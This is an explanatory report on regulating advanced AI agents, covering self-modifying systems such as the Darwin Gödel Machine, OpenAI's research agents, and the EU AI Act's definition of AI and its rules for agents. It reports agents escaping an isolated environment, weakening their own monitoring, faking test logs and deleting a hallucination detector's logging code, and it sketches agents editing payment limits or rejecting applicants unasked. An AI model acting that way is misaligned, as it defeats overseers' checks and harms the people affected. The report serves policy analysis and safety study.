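Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell had described this problem two years earlier in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They propose that governments stop developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which they define as systems that choose between plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. The category includes agents trained to plan this way with reinforcement learning, but not models that merely imitate people.

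Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent that maximises reward over a long period gains from permanently securing the source of that reward. People might interfere, so a capable enough agent also gains from preventing them. They think testing can't rule this out, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over, and a test that gives it a real chance to misbehave is itself dangerous. Since regulators can't safely measure how capable such an agent is, Cohen and colleagues want the rules to depend on the resources used to build it, such as computing power, and want developers to report what they are building.

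The 2026 incidents support the point about tests surprisingly well. The exercises that reached the real internet were dangerous, and the simulated replays are hard to learn from because the models can detect that they are simulations. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not predict misbehaviour this severe. This is evidence that current tests are unreliable, but it doesn't establish that no test could work. None of the incidents involved an agent that behaved well in order to pass a test and then turned on its developer.

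Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, oppose this kind of restriction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that governments would struggle to enforce limits on who can build powerful AI, and that concentrating it in a few hands would make society more fragile. They prefer ordinary engineering controls, such as giving each system only the access it needs. Fairly ordinary controls would have prevented the harm in most of the 2026 cases, which supports their approach. But such controls can fail, as they did in the Hugging Face breach, where the agents got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

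Mitchell and colleagues would also prohibit some agents, but the ban would cover those that write and run code beyond preset limits, regardless of how far ahead they plan. Existing rules mostly use other categories. The EU AI Act classifies many systems by intended purpose, and the US policy on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber tools.

It is doubtful that long-term planning is the right property to restrict. The Claude models were pursuing a goal that would have ended within a day or two, and they had no stake in anything afterwards. A rule about long-term goals might not have covered them. A limit on computing power probably would have, but it would also cover models that never act as agents and agents that can't act without a person's approval. Cohen and colleagues could reply that they are trying to prevent a permanent loss of control, which is much worse than a breach that a company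 can clean up. Such a loss may well require a long planning horizon. An impossible task, an open choice of means and a route to the internet were enough for the break-ins that have happened so far.

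## Self-modification: the Darwin Gödel Machine and AI that does AI research

The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 did so without rewriting themselves. Self-modification would let a system change itself, including the parts that constrain it. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe worry about this most, because a system that gets better at AI research could use that skill to improve itself further. The best-documented examples so far come from research prototypes and AI companies' laboratories, where people still make the main decisions.

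### What a system can change

The benefits office's agent could modify itself most easily by changing its scaffold. If it keeps misreading scanned leases, it might write itself a better tool for reading them. Changing its weights takes more work, because it has to collect training data, run the training and switch to the new weights. It could also help to build its successor, as agents at AI companies already do.

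A self-modifying agent might also change its own permissions or monitoring. Suppose its scaffold requires an official's approval for every payment above $5,000. An agent that can edit this code could raise the limit to $5 million by adding three zeros. The change would let it do far more harm without making it more capable.

Self-modification should be separated from learning after deployment mainly because a system that edits its own code chooses what to change, and that can include a safeguard unless somebody has put it out of the system's reach. When a system learns in use, outside data drives the change and a fixed procedure determines what the data can affect. The pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues studied could revise their profit estimates, but they could not add to the fifteen prices they chose from. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the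 company's monitoring of them.

An agent's notes to itself are a borderline case, but they can only influence the model, not rewrite the line of code that requests an official's approval.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove mathematically that the new version was better. Nobody has built a practical one, because such proofs are infeasible for most real changes. For example, even a new tool that seems obviously useful might make the model using it perform worse.

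In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then produces one new agent in each of 80 rounds.

At the start of each round, the system picks a parent at random from an archive of all the working agents so far, favouring agents that score well and have few children. A simplified version of this rule divides each agent's score by one plus its number of children. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, while one that scores 30 per cent and has no children gets 0.3. The weaker agent is three times as likely to become the parent because the system has explored it less.

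The parent examines the logs of its past tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system then tests this new agent on 10 programming tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more tasks, and the strongest agents get a longer test. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, a bad change made later progress harder.

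After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real faults in Python software. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements were fairly ordinary. For example, agents learned to view a few lines of a file rather than the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. The improvements also worked with other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

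A fixed program could also have found better tools, so the gains alone don't show that the agents got better at improving themselves. To check, the researchers ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its scores rose at first but soon levelled off, which is fairly good evidence that better agents also made better changes. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving.

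The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could not change the model's weights, the benchmarks, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. They also ran in isolated environments with time limits. Other systems lack some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

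### Raising the score without doing the task

Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents claimed to have run software tests when they had not, and made up logs in which the tests passed. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to stop this. They scored agents with a function that used special markers in the logs to detect invented tool use. One agent was told to leave the markers alone, but it removed the code that logged them, which disabled the detector and earned the agent a perfect score without fixing the problem.

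GPT-4o's flattery also raised a score without improving the answers. Unlike GPT-4o, which could not change how OpenAI counted thumbs-up ratings, the coding agent could change the evidence its score depended on. That ability is worse in a system that builds new agents from its high scorers, because an agent that cheats its way to a perfect score is likely to become a parent and pass on its altered code. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark misses something important, such as safety, the loop could amplify the fault over many generations.

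The researchers could trace the cheating because the archive records every change to the code. Reading through the changes would be unmanageable if there were 80,000 instead of 80, and later agents' code may be harder to understand. A simpler protection is to keep the scoring code where no agent can edit it. Zhang and colleagues suggest going further by giving such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

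### AlphaEvolve and the models behind it

The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its language model, but AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has improved the training of the models that power it. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's applications.

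Much of the computation in training a language model is matrix multiplication. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had sped up one such operation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this was a case of AI helping to build its own successor.

The effect was small, though. A 100-day training run would finish one day sooner, and halving the time would take about 69 such savings, each on top of the last. People also did a good deal of the work, since they had to state the problem and usually provide the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months working out how to steer it towards valid solutions.

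### Agents in OpenAI's laboratory

AI companies now use agents in most parts of their research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

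A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish their work unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share they finished rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, calls the second kind of work core software engineering.

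These figures are useful because they come from real work rather than a benchmark. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve, so the October tasks may not match those from March. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether a task had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

The speedup in the research itself is harder to estimate. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that 3.1 times the working hours need not mean 3.1 times the scientific output.

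### The argument for runaway improvement

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

Whether this follows depends on how quickly research gets harder. In a simple model, AI does all the research on AI, and software that is twice as good does research twice as fast. Suppose the first doubling in quality takes 12 months and each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before. The second doubling then takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, and each later one also takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would take 12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months in total, so the model predicts infinitely good software within four years.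 That is impossible, so some limit outside the model must stop the process, but a great deal could change first.

If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months. Progress slows even though AI does all the research. If each doubling needs exactly twice as much work as the last, every doubling takes 12 months, which is ordinary exponential growth.

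In this model, full automation therefore leads to an explosion only if the work needed per doubling grows by a factor of less than two each time. Nobody knows the real factor for AI research, and it could change as research progresses, since the easiest improvements tend to come first.

### What could slow it down

The model also assumes that better software speeds up every part of research, but some parts may not get faster. For example, an experiment may need 1,000 chips for a week, no matter how cleverly an agent designed it.

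Suppose that, of the 12 months the first doubling takes, 9.6 are work that AI can speed up and 2.4 are waiting for experiments to run. Each doubling needs 1.5 times as much of both as the one before. The time spent on work still shrinks by a quarter with each doubling, from 9.6 months to 7.2, 5.4 and then 4.05, but the waiting grows from 2.4 months to 3.6, 5.4 and 8.1. The doublings now take 12, 10.8, 10.8 and 12.15 months. Although waiting took up only a fifth of the first doubling, the third is no faster than the second, and the fourth is slower.

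A defender of the runaway argument could reply that AI might also reduce the waiting by designing smaller experiments or using chips more efficiently. AlphaEvolve has done a little of this. Companies are also buying more chips, although that depends on factories and power stations as well as software.

Evidence so far suggests that computing power is a constraint. OpenAI calls it a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In August, the company restricted where researchers could run its Astra model because it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, Astra-class models used 59.2 per cent less computing power in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other uses for the chips, though this doesn't show how much faster research would go with more of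 them.

The tasks that agents do badly are another bottleneck. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' time. Some of that time will probably go to code that serves models, where the success rate is 25 per cent. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what the agents produced. But this bottleneck may not last, since the unaided success rate on shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

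Human approval also slows the process. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. On 20 July, for example, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. But a company can remove this bottleneck whenever it likes, unlike a shortage of chips, and a laboratory that fears losing to a competitor has a strong reason to let agents approve more of each other's work.

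AI is clearly speeding up parts of AI research, but there is no good evidence yet that the whole process has entered a runaway feedback loop. The bottlenecks make an intelligence explosion less likely but don't rule it out. They also offer little protection against an agent that changes its own safeguards, since it can edit a payment limit without many chips or a scientific breakthrough.

### Company thresholds and the SAFE AI Act

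Some AI companies have set thresholds for automated research in their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research, or if it leads to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher.

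These thresholds target the right property, but they are hard to apply. A test based on several months of very fast progress detects the danger only after that progress has happened. Comparisons with 2024 also get harder as fewer people remember how long the work took without agents. The companies also wrote these rules themselves and can change them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. The company also thinks the law should require AI developers to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a similar requirement that firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require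 firms to disclose how they use AI*.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would go further. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of it in November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement. It would let CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department, require companies to stay within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing their models. CAISI could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

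Limits on inputs such as computing power would probably be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. A regulator can count chips, but a single measure of capability could mislead, because the November figures show that an agent can be very good at one research task and poor at another. OpenAI's experience in August suggests, though, that a company would respond to a limit on one model mostly by moving the chips to others, so the limit would have to cover all of the company's research to slow it down.

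The oversight power may be more useful than either limit against an agent that tampers with its own monitoring, because an agent can do this without becoming more capable. The power's usefulness would depend heavily on what counts as meaningful oversight, since a person who approves thousands of changes a day without reading them would satisfy a weak rule and catch very little.

Hashim and colleagues consider timing the draft's biggest weakness. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

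## The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers software only if it is an "AI system" as defined in Article 3(1), apart from separate rules for general-purpose models. Misjudging whether software meets this definition can be expensive, since fines for the practices that the Act bans can reach 7 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025).

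How much harm a system could do plays no part in the definition. What matters is mainly how people built it.

### The seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements. The table explains each one and applies it to Robodebt's program.

| Element | Meaning | Robodebt's program |
|---|---|---|
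| Machine-based | The system runs on hardware and software | Meets it |
| Autonomy | It works with at least some independence from people | Probably meets it, since it raised debts by itself |
| Adaptiveness | It may learn after deployment, but doesn't have to | Doesn't need to meet it |
| Objectives | It has goals, which its developer may have stated or which may be implicit | Meets it, since it looked for overpayments |
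| Inference | It infers from its input how to generate outputs | Fails, since people wrote all its rules |
| Outputs | It produces results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Meets it |
| Influence | Its outputs can affect physical or virtual environments | Meets it |

Inference therefore decides the matter. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker considers it the only element that separates AI systems from conventional software, according to Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*

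Recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that help to interpret the Act, gives inference two meanings: obtaining outputs, which almost any program does, and deriving a model or an algorithm from data or other inputs, which is much less common. The recital lists two kinds of technique that make inference possible: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which reason from knowledge that people have encoded. It excludes from the definition systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

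Autonomy is a much easier requirement to meet. The Commission considers a program autonomous enough if someone types in the inputs and the program generates the output by itself. Poretschkin and Naeven point out that conventional software can do this too. The Commission's wording could also mean that a system has no autonomy if it follows only rules set by humans, but then the autonomy requirement would add very little to the inference requirement.

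The word "may" makes learning after deployment optional, which greatly widens the Act's reach. ECB Banking Supervision, the part of the European Central Bank that oversees large banks, studied how 13 banks used AI for credit scoring and fraud detection and found no learning after deployment. If the Act required such learning, it would cover none of those models. The Commission counts inference during a system's development, so a model that learned from data remains an AI system after its developer freezes the weights.

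### From a list of techniques to a single test

In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a definition of AI based on making predictions, recommendations or decisions. It is much like the US statutory definition that President Trump's executive order kept. The OECD definition doesn't mention inference, so it fits Robodebt's program about as well as it fits a language model.

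The Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its first draft of the Act in 2021 and added a list of techniques in an annex. Software counted as AI if its developers had used at least one of them. The list included machine learning but also general statistical and optimisation methods, and many scholars objected that this would cover a lot of conventional software. Others worried that a list would miss future techniques, or that legislators could not update it fast enough.

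Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar, thought the fear of overreach was exaggerated. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019, later revised to discuss the draft), he called the draft's definition of AI an "empty shell". The draft's real scope came from combining the listed techniques with a second list of high-risk uses, so a statistician who used a listed method for something harmless would have had almost no duties.

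In a 2022 compromise draft, the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, replaced the list of techniques with two recitals. One named logistic regression, a common statistical method, as a form of machine learning. The final Act made inference the test, in wording close to the OECD's updated definition, and no longer mentioned regression. The law firm CMS, in *“AI systems” within the meaning of the AI Act*, concludes that legislators clearly had certain technologies in mind but wanted to commit themselves only to the minimum.

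### What the Commission leaves out and keeps in

The Commission published its guidelines on the definition on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply, and formally adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) still refers readers to the July 2025 version. Legislators left the definition in Article 3(1) unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

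The guidelines exclude four groups of software. Basic data processing, such as a database search for last month's customers or a dashboard that charts sales, follows explicit instructions. Classical heuristics are problem-solving methods that people programmed, such as those in a traditional chess program. Simple prediction systems do little more than take an average, for example by using last week's mean temperature as tomorrow's forecast. The fourth group improves or speeds up established mathematical methods, and includes machine-learning models that make weather simulations run faster.

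Under the guidelines, the definition covers all the main kinds of machine learning, from spam filters to language models. It also covers some software that learned nothing from data, such as early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which applied knowledge encoded from doctors to a patient's symptoms. The Act supports this reading. Article 10(6), which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reworded, sets rules for high-risk AI systems whose developers did not train a model.

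These lists are hard to reconcile. The Commission counts search among the AI techniques but excludes the chess program, which works by searching through possible moves. It includes expert systems for diagnosis but refers elsewhere to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference. It excludes simple prediction systems because of their performance, while accepting that some of them technically use machine learning. Matheson's *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an “AI system”* says businesses did not get the legal certainty they had hoped for.

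### Sorting five systems

The next table applies Article 3(1), recital 12 and the guidelines to five systems.

| System | AI system? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A debt rule like Robodebt's | No | People defined all its rules |
| A credit score built by regression | Disputed | Data set the numbers in its formula, but the guidelines seem to exclude regression |
| A hand-written expert system | Usually | It reasons from knowledge that people encoded, which recital 12 includes |
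| A recommender that updates itself from users' clicks | Yes | It learned from data how to make recommendations |
| An AI agent | Yes | Its language model learned from data how to generate outputs |

The most worrying properties of the recommender and the agent don't affect whether they count as AI systems under the Act. The recommender would still count if its developer stopped it from learning on the first day, and the agent would still count if it lost access to all its tools.

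The debt rule and the expert system are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because people wrote everything in both. Unlike the debt rule, an expert system combines its rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote out beforehand. For example, one rule might link a fever and a stiff neck to possible meningitis, while another recommends a test whenever meningitis is possible. But ordinary programs also combine rules. If a benefits agency put Robodebt's averaging rule into an expert system with several hundred others, the Act might well cover it, and recipients would get the same false debts as before.

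### The dispute over regression

Lenders often use logistic regression to build credit scores. The method gives each fact about an applicant a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a probability of default:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In an invented example, z starts at −2, rises by 1.2 for each recent late payment and falls by 0.3 for each €1,000 of monthly income. For an applicant with two recent late payments and a monthly income of €3,000, z is −2 + 2.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, which gives a 38 per cent chance of default. The lender's staff chose the formula and which facts to include, but data on past borrowers determined the numbers −2, 1.2 and −0.3.

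Under recital 12, the regression that banks use in credit checks looks like an AI system, since its rules were not defined solely by people. *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that the Commission told national governments the same in 2024, while banks were lobbying for the opposite. A couple of months later, the Commission's guidelines mentioned linear and logistic regression in a paragraph about excluded systems. Leaseurope, which represents leasing companies, says that it and other financial groups helped bring about this narrower view. The Association of German Banks reads the guidelines as clearly excluding the regression used in credit checks.

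The paragraph is much less clear than that. Read literally, it excludes systems that improve or speed up methods such as regression, rather than regression itself. It also describes the excluded models as systems that can infer but do no more than basic data processing. Poretschkin and Naeven point out that this contradicts recital 12, under which the ability to infer goes beyond basic data processing. In November 2025, ECB Banking Supervision still considered it unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI. The European Central Bank (2026) then asked for the high-risk category to expressly exclude regression models that lenders use by themselves for credit scoring.

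To make such cases easier to compare, Poretschkin and Naeven grade each system by how far data determine the way it turns inputs into outputs. At level 0, people specify everything. At level 1, data determine the numbers in a fixed formula, and at level 2, they also determine the choice among options that people have listed. At level 3, data determine the structure itself, as when an algorithm constructs a decision tree. At level 4, which includes large language models, data also shape how the system represents its inputs. Poretschkin and Naeven consider level 0 clearly outside the definition and levels 3 and 4 inside it, but are uncertain about levels 1 and 2.

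They then built two credit scorecards from a dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For one, an algorithm chose which facts to use and where to divide them into bands, such as income ranges. For the other, people made these choices after looking at statistics. Both used logistic regression to set the points.

The two scorecards gave nearly identical results. A single payment that was 30 to 59 days late lowered an applicant's score by 13 points on the automated scorecard and 14 on the manual one. When comparing a borrower who defaulted with one who did not, the automated scorecard ranked them correctly about 85.2 per cent of the time and the manual one 85.0 per cent. But the automated scorecard is at level 3 and the manual one at level 1, so only the automated one is clearly an AI system. If the courts exclude level 1, a lender could avoid the Act by having its staff choose the facts and draw the bands,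 and still turn down almost the same people.

### The charge of misdirection

Robodebt is the clearest evidence that the definition leaves out dangerous systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits, as Robodebt did. A European copy would still escape the rules for high-risk uses because they apply only to systems that meet the Act's definition of AI. In January 2025, a coalition of European civil society groups urged the Commission to keep simple systems within the definition. They warned that a developer could avoid the Act by turning an AI system into a rule-based one with the same functions and risks.

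Industry worries more that the Act will cover harmless statistical methods. The Association of German Banks argues that regression is not a black box and poses none of the risks the Act is meant to address. The European Central Bank makes a similar argument and adds that banks' regression models are already extensively supervised.

But a score can be easy to explain and still be unfair. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. With logistic regression, applicants from a marginalised group got a favourable result only 0.67 times as often as others, although the model did not use sensitive characteristics. With a neural network, the ratio fell to 0.58. These figures come from one lender, but they suggest that regression is less unfair than more complex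 models and can still do harm. Correcting for the bias raised the ratio to about 0.85 with little loss of accuracy, so a legal duty to look for such bias could do a lot of good.

One defence of the definition is that other laws already deal with software that follows fixed rules. The AI Act leaves the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, in force. It restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement if they have legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not the software counts as AI. Administrative law also lets people challenge unlawful decisions by public bodies.

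Fixed rules don't escape regulation altogether, but ordinary laws may stop harm too late. Robodebt was unlawful under ordinary Australian law, yet it ran for four years. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess them before release, and so before a faulty rule has hurt anyone.

Defenders can also argue that a broad term lasts longer than a list of techniques. So far the definition has done so, since it covers today's agents without amendment. The Commission's guidelines are less durable. They treat many years of established use as a possible sign that a system does only basic data processing. By that standard, today's methods could drop out of the definition as they become familiar, even if they cause as much harm as income averaging did in Robodebt, after the Australian government had already used it for years.

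The best defence of the definition is that the Act's risk tiers, not the definition itself, determine how much a company has to do. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. A spam filter is an AI system, but its developer will usually have no requirements to meet. This answers much of the complaint that the definition covers harmless statistics, though not for credit scoring, which is on the high-risk list.

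The Act's risk tiers do not answer the complaint about Robodebt, because they apply only to systems that meet the definition. They can spare a mild system from strict requirements, so leaving a dangerous system out of the definition is a worse mistake than including a mild one. Extending the Act to fixed rules would mostly affect programs in high-risk uses, such as decisions about benefits. Governments run many of these programs, so the extension could be expensive, but the expense seems justified for programs that can take people's money without an official's approval.

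### Naming risky properties instead of AI

Schuett would avoid these problems by not using the term "AI" to set the scope of a law. He tests existing definitions of AI against six requirements. A legal definition should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. He finds that the existing definitions clearly meet only the flexibility requirement.

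He wants legislators to start from the risk they hope to reduce, then name the techniques, applications and capabilities that cause it. One of his examples is a law that covers the use of supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples) for facial recognition in law enforcement. He thought the 2021 draft came close to this approach and suggested that it also name capabilities. The final Act kept the list of high-risk uses but dropped the list of techniques, so its definition of AI no longer depends on that list.

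The capabilities Schuett discusses include making decisions without human involvement and making decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A law that applied to systems with both capabilities would have covered Robodebt, regardless of how it was programmed. It would also cover an agent that stops benefit payments by itself, but not one that drafts letters for an official to sign. Such a law would come close to regulating authority to act, and in these cases it would match the danger much better than a test of whether the system uses inference.

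Schuett's approach has weaknesses too, some of which he acknowledges. A capability alone is a poor guide to risk, since industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects. Combining several conditions makes a law more precise, but each condition also gives developers another way to avoid it. For example, the facial recognition law would not cover a system that learned without labels. Techniques can also be hard to tell apart. Schuett contrasts a recruiting system based on simple statistics with a riskier one based on supervised learning, but logistic regression is both a simple statistical method and a form of supervised learning.

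Legislators would also need to anticipate each dangerous combination. A law on automated decisions would not cover MegaSyn or Evo, which are not used to make decisions about people, so tools that can design toxins or viruses would need a separate law.

Schuett expects laws on AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work to rely more on capabilities. He suggests using recursive self-improvement, which he defines as an agent's ability to "iteratively improve its own performance". That definition is far too broad for the purpose, because it would include the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated, which learned to earn higher profits but could not change their own code.

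## The EU AI Act's treatment of agents and of systems that change

Under the EU AI Act, a company's duties for an AI system depend mostly on what the system is for, while separate rules apply to general-purpose models. An AI agent usually falls under both sets of rules, because it is a system built around such a model.

### How duties attach

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, describes four levels of risk for AI systems. The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are legal but have to meet strict requirements. For some others, such as chatbots, the main duty is to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI. Most systems are subject to no specific duties.

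A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product whose safety an outside body already has to check, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and critical infrastructure, with exceptions for minor tasks. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must manage the system's risks, check its data and make human oversight possible before selling it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties, such as monitoring it and suspending it if it seems dangerous.

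The Act's high-risk list classifies systems by their intended purpose, meaning what the provider says they are for. Regulators look for this purpose in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The same software can therefore be high-risk or not, depending on the use its provider states.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, with fewer requirements for open-source models. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, test it against attacks, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

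A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold.

### An office agent under the Act

A hypothetical software firm in Lyon sells businesses an agent that answers email, arranges meetings and summarises documents. The firm built the agent on another company's language model, which is above the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The model's developer has the duties for systemic risk, and the Lyon firm is the provider of the agent.

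Adapting the model would not normally make the Lyon firm a provider of the model too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes Commission guidelines under which a firm that adapts a model becomes a provider only if it retrains the model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. None of the agent's tasks is on the high-risk list, so the Lyon firm mainly has to meet the transparency rules.

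Then a manager at a warehouse company, one of the firm's customers, tells the agent to rank 140 job applicants. That use is on the high-risk list, and who has to meet the requirements depends on how the Lyon firm described its product.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, an agent counts as high-risk from the start if its provider advertises it for all kinds of office work and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting CVs. The guidelines are not binding, and *Draft high-risk guidelines* (EU AI Regulation Decoded, 2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for a final version.

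If the Lyon firm had clearly ruled out recruitment everywhere, the warehouse company would have changed the system's intended purpose and become the provider itself. It would then have to document and assess a system it didn't build and might not understand.

The Act is hardest to apply when nobody asks for a ranking. Suppose the manager goes on holiday and tells the agent to clear the inbox, which contains the 140 applications. The agent scores them and sends 100 rejections. The Lyon firm had ruled out this use and the manager never asked for it, so it is doubtful that either changed the intended purpose. A regulator might say that the firm should have foreseen the problem, but the Act's duty to assess foreseeable misuse applies only to systems already classified as high-risk. The rejected applicants would still have rights under data protection law.

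Nannini and colleagues advise companies that can't predict how customers will use an agent to either exclude high-risk uses by both contract and technical means, or build the agent to the strictest standard they can foresee. A technical barrier would be better than a contract in the inbox case, because an agent that can only draft emails can't reject anyone by itself.

A company can't easily avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among several agents. If the agents supply data to a system that makes a decision, the Commission's draft guidelines treat the whole arrangement as one system, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026).

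### What the list of uses leaves out

The Act's reliance on intended purpose protects job applicants fairly well, but intended purpose is a poor measure of how much an agent is authorised to do. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine common types and work out which laws apply to each. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, but being able to trigger payments or to write and deploy code does not in itself make an agent high-risk. A payment agent would be high-risk if it also assessed people's creditworthiness. So a company could let an agent pay million-euro invoices without approval and have fewer duties under the Act than if it used an agent to rank applicants for a human recruiter.

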